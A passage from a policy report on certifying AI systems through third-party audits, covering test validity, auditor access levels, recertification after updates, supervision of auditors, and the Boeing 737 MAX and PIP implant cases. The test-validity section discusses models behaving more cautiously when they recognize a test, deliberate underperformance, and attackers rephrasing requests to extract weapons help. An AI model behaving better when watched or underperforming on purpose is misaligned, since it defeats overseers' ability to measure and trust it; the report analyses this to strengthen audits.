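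A precise rule may lead companies to aim at the measure and neglect the risk behind it. It can also cover too little. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology, New York City's law on hiring software appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals general and durable and let auditing practices change with the technology. That seems sensible for audits that inform a regulator, but when a company needs a certificate to sell its product, somebody still has to turn the general goals into a pass mark.

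No such pass mark exists for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed set of audit criteria. Existing laws mostly require developers to have safety policies and say little about what the policies must achieve. In September, Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* still found no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. California's governor has asked a group of experts whether the state should set one, and they were due to report in November (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

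The European Union has gone further. It has legal requirements for high-risk systems and a process for turning them into technical standards. But the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) listed the lack of harmonized standards among the problems that could jeopardize the law's start. The Commission wanted to link the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support. The proposal led to this year's postponement, which gives the standards bodies more time but does not guarantee that they will finish.

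The missing standards make outside audit compulsory for biometric systems, because their providers need a notified body when there is no complete standard or substitute to apply. Audit is therefore required where auditors have the least to measure against. Each notified body would have to work out for itself what the Act's general requirements mean for, say, a product that claims to recognize emotions.

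### Tests that measure what the certificate claims

Proving that an AI system cannot do something harmful is much harder than proving that it can, because one success in a test is enough to prove that it can.

Corvane's laboratory can put an upper limit on the error rate fairly easily, by counting false matches. Suppose a laboratory tries the same approach with a chatbot, sending it 3,000 requests drawn at random from ordinary use, and receives no harmful answer. By the 3/*n* rule, it can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests produce one. But a person who wants help with a weapon will keep rephrasing the request until something works, so the rate for ordinary requests is a poor guide to that person's chances. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test safeguards against strong, determined attacks. The results of such tests depend on the attackers'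 skill, so finding no failures is only weak evidence of safety if the attackers were unskilled.

Tests can also measure the wrong thing. Researchers distinguish construct validity (whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure) from ecological validity (whether the test conditions resemble real use). A multiple-choice virology exam may measure knowledge quite well but reveal little about whether a model could guide a novice through laboratory work. A test of the model alone can also miss what the whole product does. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may still help if a user splits the task across several conversations, or if a company builds it into an agent that uses a series of tools. OpenAI also emphasized in its May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluation that a model's abilities depend on the system around it, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification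 Goes Mainstream*.

General-purpose models pose a further problem because, unlike toys and radios, they may behave differently when they detect a test. Krywko describes an August 2026 study in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but when users seemed to work at AI companies, the models' answers tended to be more cautious and their reasoning longer and more critical. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognized the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said that this is no longer visible in newer models and that the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

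If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, an auditor can certify a misbehavior rate well below the true one. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks, but in only 0.01 percent of tasks that it recognizes as tests. An auditor who runs 1,000 recognizable tests has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no misbehavior. The auditor would report, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 0.3 percent, when the true rate is more than three times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. The Transluce study does not show an effect nearly this large, but an auditor cannot rule one out without a way to measure it.

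Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors must find ways to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that anyone is watching. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use won't reveal new problems before they happen. Both points seem right, since such samples could show whether the test results were representative but would come too late for a regulator that wants to stop a dangerous release. Auditors can also look inside the model for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, but this requires much deeper access than a normal user has.

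Some other threats to validity have simpler remedies. A company that sees the test questions can train its next model on them, so Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' test material without consent. Auditors can add marked "canary" data to a test set to help them detect later whether a model trained on it. They should also record their questions, measures and criteria for success before they see any results.

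To test whether a method works, a regulator could plant a defect in some of ten systems, give all ten to a laboratory, and count how many of the defects it finds. Existing methods for face matching would probably do well. Methods for general-purpose models would probably do worse. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found that many questions remain about the state of the science, even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

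### Enough access to support the conclusion

An auditor's conclusion can't be stronger than the evidence the auditor could see, as Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Most audits of leading models at the time relied on "black-box" access, in which the auditor submits inputs and observes outputs. An auditor with "white-box" access to the model's internal workings can attack it more effectively, study how it produces its answers and retrain it to see what it might do without its safeguards. The paper also argued for "outside-the-box" access to information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

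Casper later contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues), which turns these distinctions into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level describes how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions, whether favorable or not.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the audit can reveal | What it can still miss | Time and estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs from several versions of a system, with some safety filters on or off; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents; any concealment | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
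| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, detailed safety documents, staff in several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and relevant internal communications, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties | Several years; several million dollars a year |
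| AAL-4, very high | Records that reveal tampering; hardware checks; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

An auditor who sees little beyond a system's outputs can reach a conclusion like "in three weeks of testing, we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks." That is useful, but it doesn't establish that the system or the company's other systems lack this ability. Developers usually have many versions of a model, including internal ones with fewer restrictions, so an audit of the best-known product can miss a riskier one.

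Internal documents and interviews let an auditor judge the company's conduct as well as its product. At AAL-2, the auditor can repeat some of the company's own tests and check whether managers followed the release procedure. The auditor might also discover that a company with a well-protected public product stores the model carelessly, so a thief could steal it and run it without the product's safeguards. These conclusions still assume that the sampled records are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

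An auditor with full access to the models and continuous records of the company's use of computing power no longer has to trust the company about most of this. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become practical in early to mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. The estimates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are speculative.

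More access does not automatically produce better evidence, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than an auditor with none, because neither can get anything done. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, since employees can explain which documents matter. A regulator can check whether access was sufficient by comparing each conclusion in an audit report with the evidence it would require. For example, if the report concludes that the company is not developing a more dangerous model, it should explain how the auditor could have found one. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw a negative inference, as financial auditors do.

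Companies have recently offered outside evaluators much more access than they used to. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators had only the same access as ordinary users. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. According to Krywko, evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavorable. In an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum welcomed such calls from company leaders and asked companies to bring in several organizations with different expertise and to let evaluators disclose their methods, findings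 and degree of access.

Close access to a company may make auditors less critical of it. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that giving evaluators desks alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Voluntary access is a poor basis for a certification scheme, because the company can narrow it when an audit becomes uncomfortable. The legal right in Illinois to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit is a firmer basis, but nobody will know how companies interpret it until the first audits.

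Technology may eventually reduce the conflict between access and secrecy. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested OpenMined's PySyft, software that lets an auditor examine a model while protecting both sides' secrets. So far it has worked only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

### Enough competent auditors

If there are too few auditors, companies wait or the regulator approves people who can't do the work. A regulator can estimate the shortage by comparing the number of audits the law requires each year with the number that qualified teams could complete. The size of the shortage depends heavily on the kind of audit. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed auditors for only about five developers, but each audit would need many specialists. A scheme for face-recognition products would need far more audits, but each would be simpler.

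Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because otherwise some roles can't be audited. For a frontier developer, that might mean experts in machine learning, computer security, biological weapons and corporate governance. Few organizations have all of these experts. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. They also suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills.

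In November 2025 the European Commission reported delays in designating both the national authorities and the notified bodies, the organizations that would carry out conformity assessments under the AI Act. The first delay prolongs the second, because a country cannot designate notified bodies until it has an authority to do so. The Commission proposed a single application and a single assessment for organizations that seek designation under both the AI Act and existing product law, and promised guidelines on the competence they need. These steps would help most with organizations that already certify products such as medical devices, since they know how to run an assessment but may know much less about AI.

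The requirements for people who evaluate general-purpose models are also unsettled. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

The number of AI assurance firms in Britain is a poor guide to how many could carry out a demanding independent audit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's market for AI assurance, the British term for measuring and communicating whether AI systems are trustworthy. These companies added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, an average of roughly £1.9 million each. But the count includes companies that check their own systems, and third-party specialists were a relatively small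 part of the market. The department also identified problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025), which examines whether AI assurance should become a profession, called the field fragmented and its efforts largely ad hoc.

Opponents of mandatory audits can argue that a law should not require companies to hire experts who barely exist. Technology trade associations opposed SB 813 in California, where the Chamber of Commerce doubted that a small commission could have enough expertise even to write the standards. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a Chicago Tribune column, put the objection most directly, saying that the Illinois statute "describes a profession that does not exist."

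The usual reply is that a mandate creates the profession. Few people will spend years training as AI auditors, and few firms will hire them, while companies can decline to buy audits. Illinois gives the market about 18 months to prepare between the law's signing and the first audit duties. Anthropic's proposed framework would move faster, requiring developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. Fathom reports that the framework pairs this duty with standards, licensing and pooled funding to help the field grow. Both Anthropic and Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier, have an interest in how these rules turn out.

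The reply is more convincing about the number of auditors than about their quality. A mandate creates demand for signed reports, and if good auditors are scarce, bad ones can supply them. Brundage and colleagues similarly warn that asking the impossible encourages corner-cutting. A regulator could reduce the danger by first requiring audits only for the few developers or products that pose the greatest risk, then extending the requirement as it approves more auditors. It could also begin with AAL-1 audits, which teams have already carried out. Brundage and colleagues count among the first of these a review by the evaluation group METR of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks.

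### A rule for when an update needs a new certificate

Corvane might change its software every week. If the certificate stays valid regardless, the laboratory's findings will eventually describe a product that no longer exists. But if every change ends the certificate, Corvane will either stop fixing faults or never have a valid one.

Suppose each weekly update has a 2 percent chance of pushing a system's false-match rate over the legal limit. If nobody retests the system and no later update brings the rate back down, the chance that it still meets the limit after a year is 0.98^52, or about 35 percent. A full audit every week isn't feasible, because even an AAL-1 audit typically takes several weeks.

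A workable rule would probably combine several triggers for a new audit. Some changes should always require one, such as replacing the underlying model, removing a safeguard or selling the product for a new purpose. For routine updates, Corvane could rerun a fixed set of tests automatically, with a new audit if the results moved by more than a set amount. The results should be compared with those of the version the laboratory certified, not last week's version, because ten updates that each increase the error rate by a harmless-looking 10 percent together multiply it by about 2.6. The certificate should also expire on a fixed date, in case a significant change doesn't set off the other triggers.

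The rule is harder to write for general-purpose systems, because important changes can happen outside the model. A developer can alter a chatbot's risks by changing its hidden instructions, relaxing a content filter, giving it a new tool or sending some users to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and propose timing checks to match the speed of change. Besides the reviews after major releases and serious incidents, auditors might examine a company's governance once or twice a year and monitor the product's behavior continuously. Brundage and colleagues report no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger recertification.

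EU law provides the outline of a rule by requiring providers to get approval for changes that could affect compliance. Important details were still unsettled in November 2025, when the European Commission was preparing guidelines on what counts as a "substantial modification". One practical check on any such rule is whether an inspector at an airport gate could find out the same day if the installed version is the certified one.

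### A regulator that can supervise the auditors

A regulator must keep supervising auditors after approving them, because a firm can lose its best staff or start to cut corners. The regulator needs legal power to inspect auditors' work, obtain the full evidence behind a report, and suspend or remove an auditor. It also needs staff who can tell a good audit from a bad one, because otherwise it won't identify bad auditors.

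Commenting on a loophole in a White House AI accord, Avani Desai asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and could benefit from stricter accreditation, but the question is still valid.

One model from accounting is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created after the Enron scandal. It sets standards for the auditors of public companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could revoke accreditation and would pay salaries above government levels. It could check an audit's quality by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. Many of its board seats would go to people from outside both AI companies and auditing firms, to keep the industry from controlling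 it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit evaluators and fund them.

A regulator's rules should state the grounds for withdrawing an auditor's approval. The June 2026 version of SB 813 listed several, including failure to follow standards, material misstatements in reports, conflicts of interest and poor documentation. A list like this makes removal easier to defend in court. Before launch, the regulator can test its powers on paper by following an imaginary case through the rules, such as a laboratory that invented test results. It should be able to tell who could demand the raw data, who could suspend the laboratory, how long that would take and what would happen to the laboratory's other certificates.

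None of the American schemes now in law would pass that exercise for an audit of a frontier developer. Illinois does not approve auditors, so it cannot withdraw approval from one, and California's criteria for designating auditors are not due until 2028. The EU has the legal powers but has been late to name the authorities that will use them.

Expertise costs a regulator less than auditing every system, but it still requires staff. When the European Commission proposed giving its AI Office oversight of more AI systems, it estimated that the work would need 53 full-time staff, and it could fill only 15 of those posts by moving people internally. The estimate covers more than supervising auditors, because those staff would oversee the systems as well as the paperwork. Still, it suggests that a regulator with a broad role in AI oversight needs dozens of specialists.

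### What can wait until after launch

In 2024 Anthropic argued, in a passage that the Assembly committee's analysis quotes, that it was not obvious which tests would be appropriate, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype scheme and collect evidence. That is a good reason to start auditing early but a weaker one for issuing certificates, because other people will rely on them while the regulator is still working out which tests to use. A regulator can run pilot audits that have no legal effect, compare the auditors' verdicts and revise the criterion before any company's right to sell depends on it.

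| Precondition | Needed before the first certificate | Can develop afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | A pass mark that auditors apply consistently, even if it covers only a few risks | Wider coverage and stricter limits |
| Test methods | A valid test of each claim on the certificate | Tests for further claims |
| Access | A legal right to the evidence behind each claim | Secure tools for deeper access |
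| Auditors | Enough for the first group of companies | Enough for the rest, if their duties start later |
| Updates | An expiry date, a duty to report changes, and a list of changes that require a new audit | Automatic monitoring |
| Regulator | Power to inspect, suspend and remove auditors, and a core of experts | A larger staff |

Legal powers are the riskiest thing to postpone. A regulator can hire more experts later, but usually only the legislature can give it new powers, and by then companies and auditors with a stake in the existing scheme may oppose the change. Vague criteria are also hard to fix once certificates have been issued. Companies that passed under a lenient interpretation will have products on the market, and the regulator will have to withdraw their certificates or tolerate two standards.

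Corvane's regulator could meet all of these conditions for a certificate limited to false-match rates if it found enough laboratories. For a frontier model in late 2026, an auditor with good access could certify that the developer followed its own procedures in the areas the auditor examined. Nobody yet has the criterion or the tests to certify that the model is safe.

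## What control does a regulator lose when it delegates monitoring?

A regulator that delegates audits usually keeps its legal authority to write rules, punish companies and order products off the market. But its staff stop visiting companies, choosing tests and reading test logs. A regulator learns when to use its authority through this routine work, and an auditor's report only partly replaces it.

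### From inspecting companies to reading reports

Suppose a border officer warns Corvane's regulator that the airport gates are mistaking siblings for each other. A regulator with its own inspectors can send them to check the next morning. If approved laboratories do all the auditing, the regulator must wait for the audit date in Corvane's contract or persuade a laboratory to go early, and Corvane will probably know that someone is coming. The regulator also can't shift auditing effort from one industry to another after a scare, because the laboratories work for their clients.

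Delegation also makes the scope of an examination more rigid. If a regulator's own inspector comes to check passport gates for false matches and notices that they store photos without encryption, the inspector can widen the inspection. A laboratory hired to test for false matches isn't paid to investigate anything else. Companies can also influence the scope, because auditors tend to look hardest at whatever a company describes as new or risky.

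Even a good audit report leaves out most of the evidence behind it, which makes patterns across companies hard to see. Suppose eight laboratories audit eight products that share a component, and each laboratory sees the same odd fault once. If chance alone would produce the fault in one audit in ten, no laboratory has much reason to worry, but the odds that chance would produce it in all eight are 1 in 100 million. A regulator that received only eight favorable reports might never learn of the problem, though it could have spotted it with all eight sets of raw results.

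When a rule is vague, whoever applies it decides what it means. Langenbucher (2026), in *AI Gatekeepers*, a law paper on private auditors of AI, points out that the meanings of "fairness" and "explainability" are far less settled than that of "materiality" is for a financial auditor. A regulator that interprets such a term can publish its reasoning and apply it to everyone, but an auditor's interpretation may stay in a confidential file. Different auditors could then interpret the same term differently for years without the regulator noticing.

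Delegation can also slow the regulator down. With annual audits, a fault that appears at a random time will be there for six months on average before the next audit begins. If the audit takes two months and the company has 30 days to pass on the report, as in Illinois, the regulator learns about the fault roughly nine months after it appeared. Incident reports can arrive much sooner, but only after something has visibly gone wrong. A regulator that wants to order a recall may also have to repeat the tests first, because it will need to defend the order in court with evidence its own staff understand.

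The loss of expertise takes longest to show. Stein and colleagues advise government AI institutes to build their expertise by doing audits themselves. An inspector who has examined a hundred face-recognition systems knows what normal results look like and which explanations to distrust. Staff don't learn this by only reading reports, and experienced inspectors may leave to work for the auditors. Losing expertise makes the other losses worse, because a regulator needs experts to know which evidence to demand and which interpretations to reject.

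### Why capable auditors are hard to control

Economists describe this kind of relationship with principal-agent theory. The regulator is the principal, who wants a task done, and the auditor is the agent, who does it. Before approval, the auditor knows more than the regulator about its own competence, and afterwards it knows more about how thoroughly it has worked.

A calculation shows why the second advantage matters. Suppose a laboratory can save $400,000 on an audit by skipping the difficult tests, and would lose $4 million if the regulator found out and withdrew its approval. Skipping the tests saves money on average if the chance of being caught is below 10 percent ($400,000 / $4 million). Many auditors would do the work properly anyway, out of professional pride or concern for their reputation. But the threat of losing approval adds little incentive if the regulator's staff cannot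 recognize a bad audit, however large the penalty. An approved auditor also answers to the company that hires and pays it.

*The Governor's Dilemma* (Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl, 2020) argues that anyone who governs through others faces a trade-off between competence and control. A regulator turns to outsiders because they have something it lacks, such as expertise, credibility or people on the ground. These same strengths make the outsiders hard to supervise and replace, so a regulator that puts competence first risks losing control of them. It can impose tight controls, but these can prevent the outsiders from using or developing the abilities it needed, and the work may then be done badly.

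In frontier AI auditing, a regulator has to trade some control over auditors for competence. Few organizations have the necessary range of experts, so a regulator that withdrew one auditor's approval might have no replacement, and the auditor would know this. Rules that protect auditors' judgment also exclude some of the people who know the technology best. The EU's AI Act, for example, bars the staff of notified bodies from taking part in developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and bars the bodies from consulting that could compromise their independence. If a regulator prescribed every test, its auditors would produce comparable results, but they might miss a danger in a new model because the tests didn't cover it.

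However, choosing less capable auditors may not give a regulator more control. Langenbucher observes that new firms in this market have no reputation to lose yet, and that some may try to win clients by giving overly positive certificates. The company it audits, rather than the regulator, controls a weak auditor of this kind. Established accounting firms do have a reputation to protect, but may have worse conflicts of interest if they also sell consulting to the companies they audit.

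The theory also leaves out the influence of the company being audited. The developer of a frontier model usually knows far more about it than any auditor does, and decides how much help to give beyond what the law requires. So when a regulator delegates monitoring, much of the control it gives up may pass to the developer. The competence-control trade-off seems most useful for comparing auditors that are equally independent of the industry. No AI auditing scheme has run long enough to test the theory properly.

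### Which losses a regulator can reverse

A regulator that is unhappy with its auditors can, in principle, withdraw their authority and do the work itself. *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck, 2017) describes how this proved very difficult with credit rating agencies, which are private firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Financial regulators had relied on these grades for decades and had written them into the requirements for banks and other firms.

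After the financial crisis, regulators wanted to rely less on credit rating agencies, which many people blamed for unreliable ratings, but they found few good substitutes. Removing ratings from the rules did little to reduce the agencies' influence, because investors kept using the ratings. Regulators then concentrated on supervising the agencies more closely. Kruck argues that this may have strengthened the agencies further by confirming that they were a legitimate part of the system and only needed improvement.

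Kruck concludes that delegated power is harder to take back if the private body was already powerful, if the regulator transferred a lot of authority to it, and if the regulator has relied on it for a long time. The regulator neglects the skills it would need to do the work itself, and everyone comes to regard the arrangement as normal. Kruck illustrates this theory with one industry and calls for comparisons with cases in which regulators regained control.

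On the first condition, specialist AI auditors are in a much weaker position than the rating agencies were, because few customers or investors would follow their verdicts without a law behind them. The large accounting firms entering the market have more power of their own. Regulators also transfer different amounts of authority. EU notified bodies issue certificates that companies need to sell their products, while California's auditors have no such power. All these schemes are young, so regulators have not yet become dependent on them.

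The six kinds of control also differ in how easily a regulator could recover them.

| What the regulator gave up | What it needs to get it back | How easily it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to examine, and when | A power to inspect, and free inspectors | Quickly, if the law preserved the power |
| Setting the scope | New audit criteria | From the next audit onward, but earlier audits will still have gaps |
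| Seeing raw evidence | A right to auditors' files | Quickly for existing files; never for evidence that nobody kept |
| Interpreting vague rules | Published guidance or decisions | Slowly, because companies have built products around the old interpretations |
| Acting quickly | Emergency powers and its own sources of information | Quickly for the powers, more slowly for the information |
| Expertise | New staff and practice at auditing | Over several years |

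### The FAA, Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether airliners are safe to fly, but it delegates much of the checking to manufacturers. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, a unit inside a company does certification work on the agency's behalf. Although the FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit as an independent group within the company, its members are Boeing employees, so this is not third-party auditing. But the case is unusually well documented, and it shows what a regulator can fail to learn even when it keeps full legal authority over a product.

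The 737 MAX was the 12th variant of an airliner dating from the 1960s, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Its larger engines changed how it handled in some situations. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. A false reading from a single sensor was enough to activate MCAS, and it could activate repeatedly.

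The FAA approved the 737 MAX design in March 2017 by amending the existing 737 certificate. In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the certification work to Boeing, including the plans for flight controls that covered MCAS. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process chose to delegate the final approval back to Boeing.

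The Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, found in 2021 that the agency did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. One reason was that the FAA relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant. Boeing did not flag MCAS, so the agency's engineers did not focus on it, according to *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). The FAA formally controlled the scope of its review, but in practice the scope depended on what Boeing chose to emphasize.

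The Department of Transportation's inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The process was inadequate because it gave little guidance on adding new technology to an old design and did not ensure that Boeing's delegates were independent enough. The FAA had not directed its oversight toward the greatest risks, and the engineers in its Boeing office struggled to balance oversight with their own certification work. World of Aviation reports that the office had just 47 employees. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations.

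Investigators disagreed about how to describe the failure. In their report, Democratic staff on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and said that the industry had captured its regulator. They also concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The inspector general had found evidence of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates in the same period, but according to Insurance Journal, none of those problems related directly to work on the MAX.

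The FAA might still have missed the flaw if it had delegated less, because its own engineers would also have needed accurate information from Boeing. Direct testing has weaknesses too. During the MAX's recertification after the crashes, the Senate Commerce Committee found, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots react to an MCAS failure. Still, a full FAA review of MCAS would have given the agency a reason to ask for the safety assessments before the plane carried passengers.

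A new airliner's design needs a type certificate, and each plane needs an airworthiness certificate, which Boeing's unit could issue at the end of production. The FAA took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, and did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of production problems. The MCAS flaw was in the design, which the type certificate covers, so having FAA inspectors sign off each finished plane would not by itself have prevented the crashes.

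The final sign-off also did not give the FAA full control over production quality. In January 2024, while the agency was still issuing the MAX certificates itself, a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in midair. The FAA then limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month. It raised the cap to 42 in 2025, and by May 2026 it had backed an increase to 47 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*).

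The agency gradually returned the authority to issue the certificates. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue them on alternating weeks for some MAX and 787 planes. This would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends. After eight months, the FAA had seen comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. It let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all MAX and 787 planes from July 20, 2026.

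The alternating weeks allowed a fairly direct comparison of the two certifiers, since the factories and aircraft models were the same. But Boeing knew that the agency was watching and had a strong reason to be careful. The comparison also covered only the last step of production, so it provides little evidence about whether Boeing's employees should judge the safety of a new design.

The FAA has been more cautious about designs. When it approved the smaller MAX-7 in August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and other novel or safety-critical areas. The review took so long partly because the plane needed changes, including a redesigned engine anti-ice system, so direct oversight does not explain the whole delay. Boeing's unit still does certification work, and in 2025 the agency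 renewed its authorization for three years.

The FAA could take back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates because it still had inspectors who could do it. Few AI regulators would have comparable staff. An outside AI auditor would be more independent than the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, but it would probably know less about the product, because those employees worked where the safety assessments were written. An outside auditor and the regulator may both be unaware of a problem that the developer's engineers know about.

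### Who answers for a wrong certificate?

Congress held the FAA to account for the 737 MAX even though Boeing employees had done most of the certification work. When the certifier is a private company working under contract, the people harmed may find it hard to hold anyone responsible. The best-known European example is the breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which filled them with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. PIP had hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, as its notified body.

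PIP went out of business after the fraud came to light, so many women sued TÜV Rheinland instead. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued in the German courts that TÜV should have made unannounced inspections, and that by checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP wasn't buying enough approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what European law required.

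In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15, February 2017), the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or review the manufacturer's business records. They did have to act if they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court accepted that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but left it to national law whether a patient could claim damages when a notified body failed in its duties.

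Langenbucher recounts how national courts then reached opposite conclusions about the same company and certificates. Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that TÜV had met its obligations because it was entitled to rely on the documents PIP supplied. French courts found TÜV negligent for issuing certificates without sufficient care, which made compensation possible for thousands of women. A later German ruling accepted that patients might have a claim against a notified body in some circumstances, though not under that body's contract with the manufacturer.

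The case combined several of these losses. PIP knew when the auditors were coming. The audit did not cover the invoices, and a document review could not show what was inside the implants. European rules for medical devices were changed after the harm had occurred and now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits, so at least one of these losses was reversible.

Delegation can also move legal responsibility away from the state. TÜV organizations inspect cars in Germany under delegated public authority, and Langenbucher explains that people harmed by a faulty inspection must make their claim against the state. When a TÜV organization does similar work as a notified body, it is a private contractor, and the state is not liable for its mistakes.

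The EU's AI Act does little to settle this question. It requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance but does not make clear whether the insurance must cover harm to the public or only claims by the company that hired them. Langenbucher thinks the narrower reading is more likely. The EU's revised product liability law covers software and lets injured people sue the developer, but it does not treat a certifier as a manufacturer. In October 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI, which would not have covered certifiers either.

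Suppose Corvane sold a certified system for finding wanted people in crowds, and guards injured someone it had misidentified. The injured person could sue Corvane under the product liability law if the system was defective, but a claim against the notified body would depend on national law. If Corvane was bankrupt, as PIP was, whether the person received any compensation could depend on the country.

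### Should auditors be strictly liable?

Under a negligence rule, an auditor pays for harm only if it was careless. Under strict liability, it pays whenever a product it certified causes harm, even if it was careful.

The traditional case for strict liability starts from the idea that reputation is a weak safeguard. An auditor with many clients has reason not to risk its reputation for one of them, but outsiders often cannot tell a bad audit from a good one, and a large client's fees may be worth more than some damage to that reputation. Supporters of strict liability cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis as evidence that reputation and negligence rules were not enough.

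Strict liability gives an auditor a financial reason to prevent any harm that is worth preventing. Suppose an extra test costs $200,000 and reduces the chance of a $100 million accident by one percentage point. The test saves $1 million on average, so an auditor that would have to pay for the accident will run it. Under a negligence rule, the auditor may skip the test if it expects a court to consider the rest of its work adequate. Courts will find it hard to judge whether an AI audit was adequate, because there is no accepted standard for what a careful audit includes.

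Full liability could bankrupt an auditor, so some supporters propose a cap. A cap makes insurance more affordable but weakens the auditor's incentive to test. If the auditor's liability in this example stopped at $10 million, the $200,000 test would save it only $100,000 on average, and it would have no financial reason to run the test.

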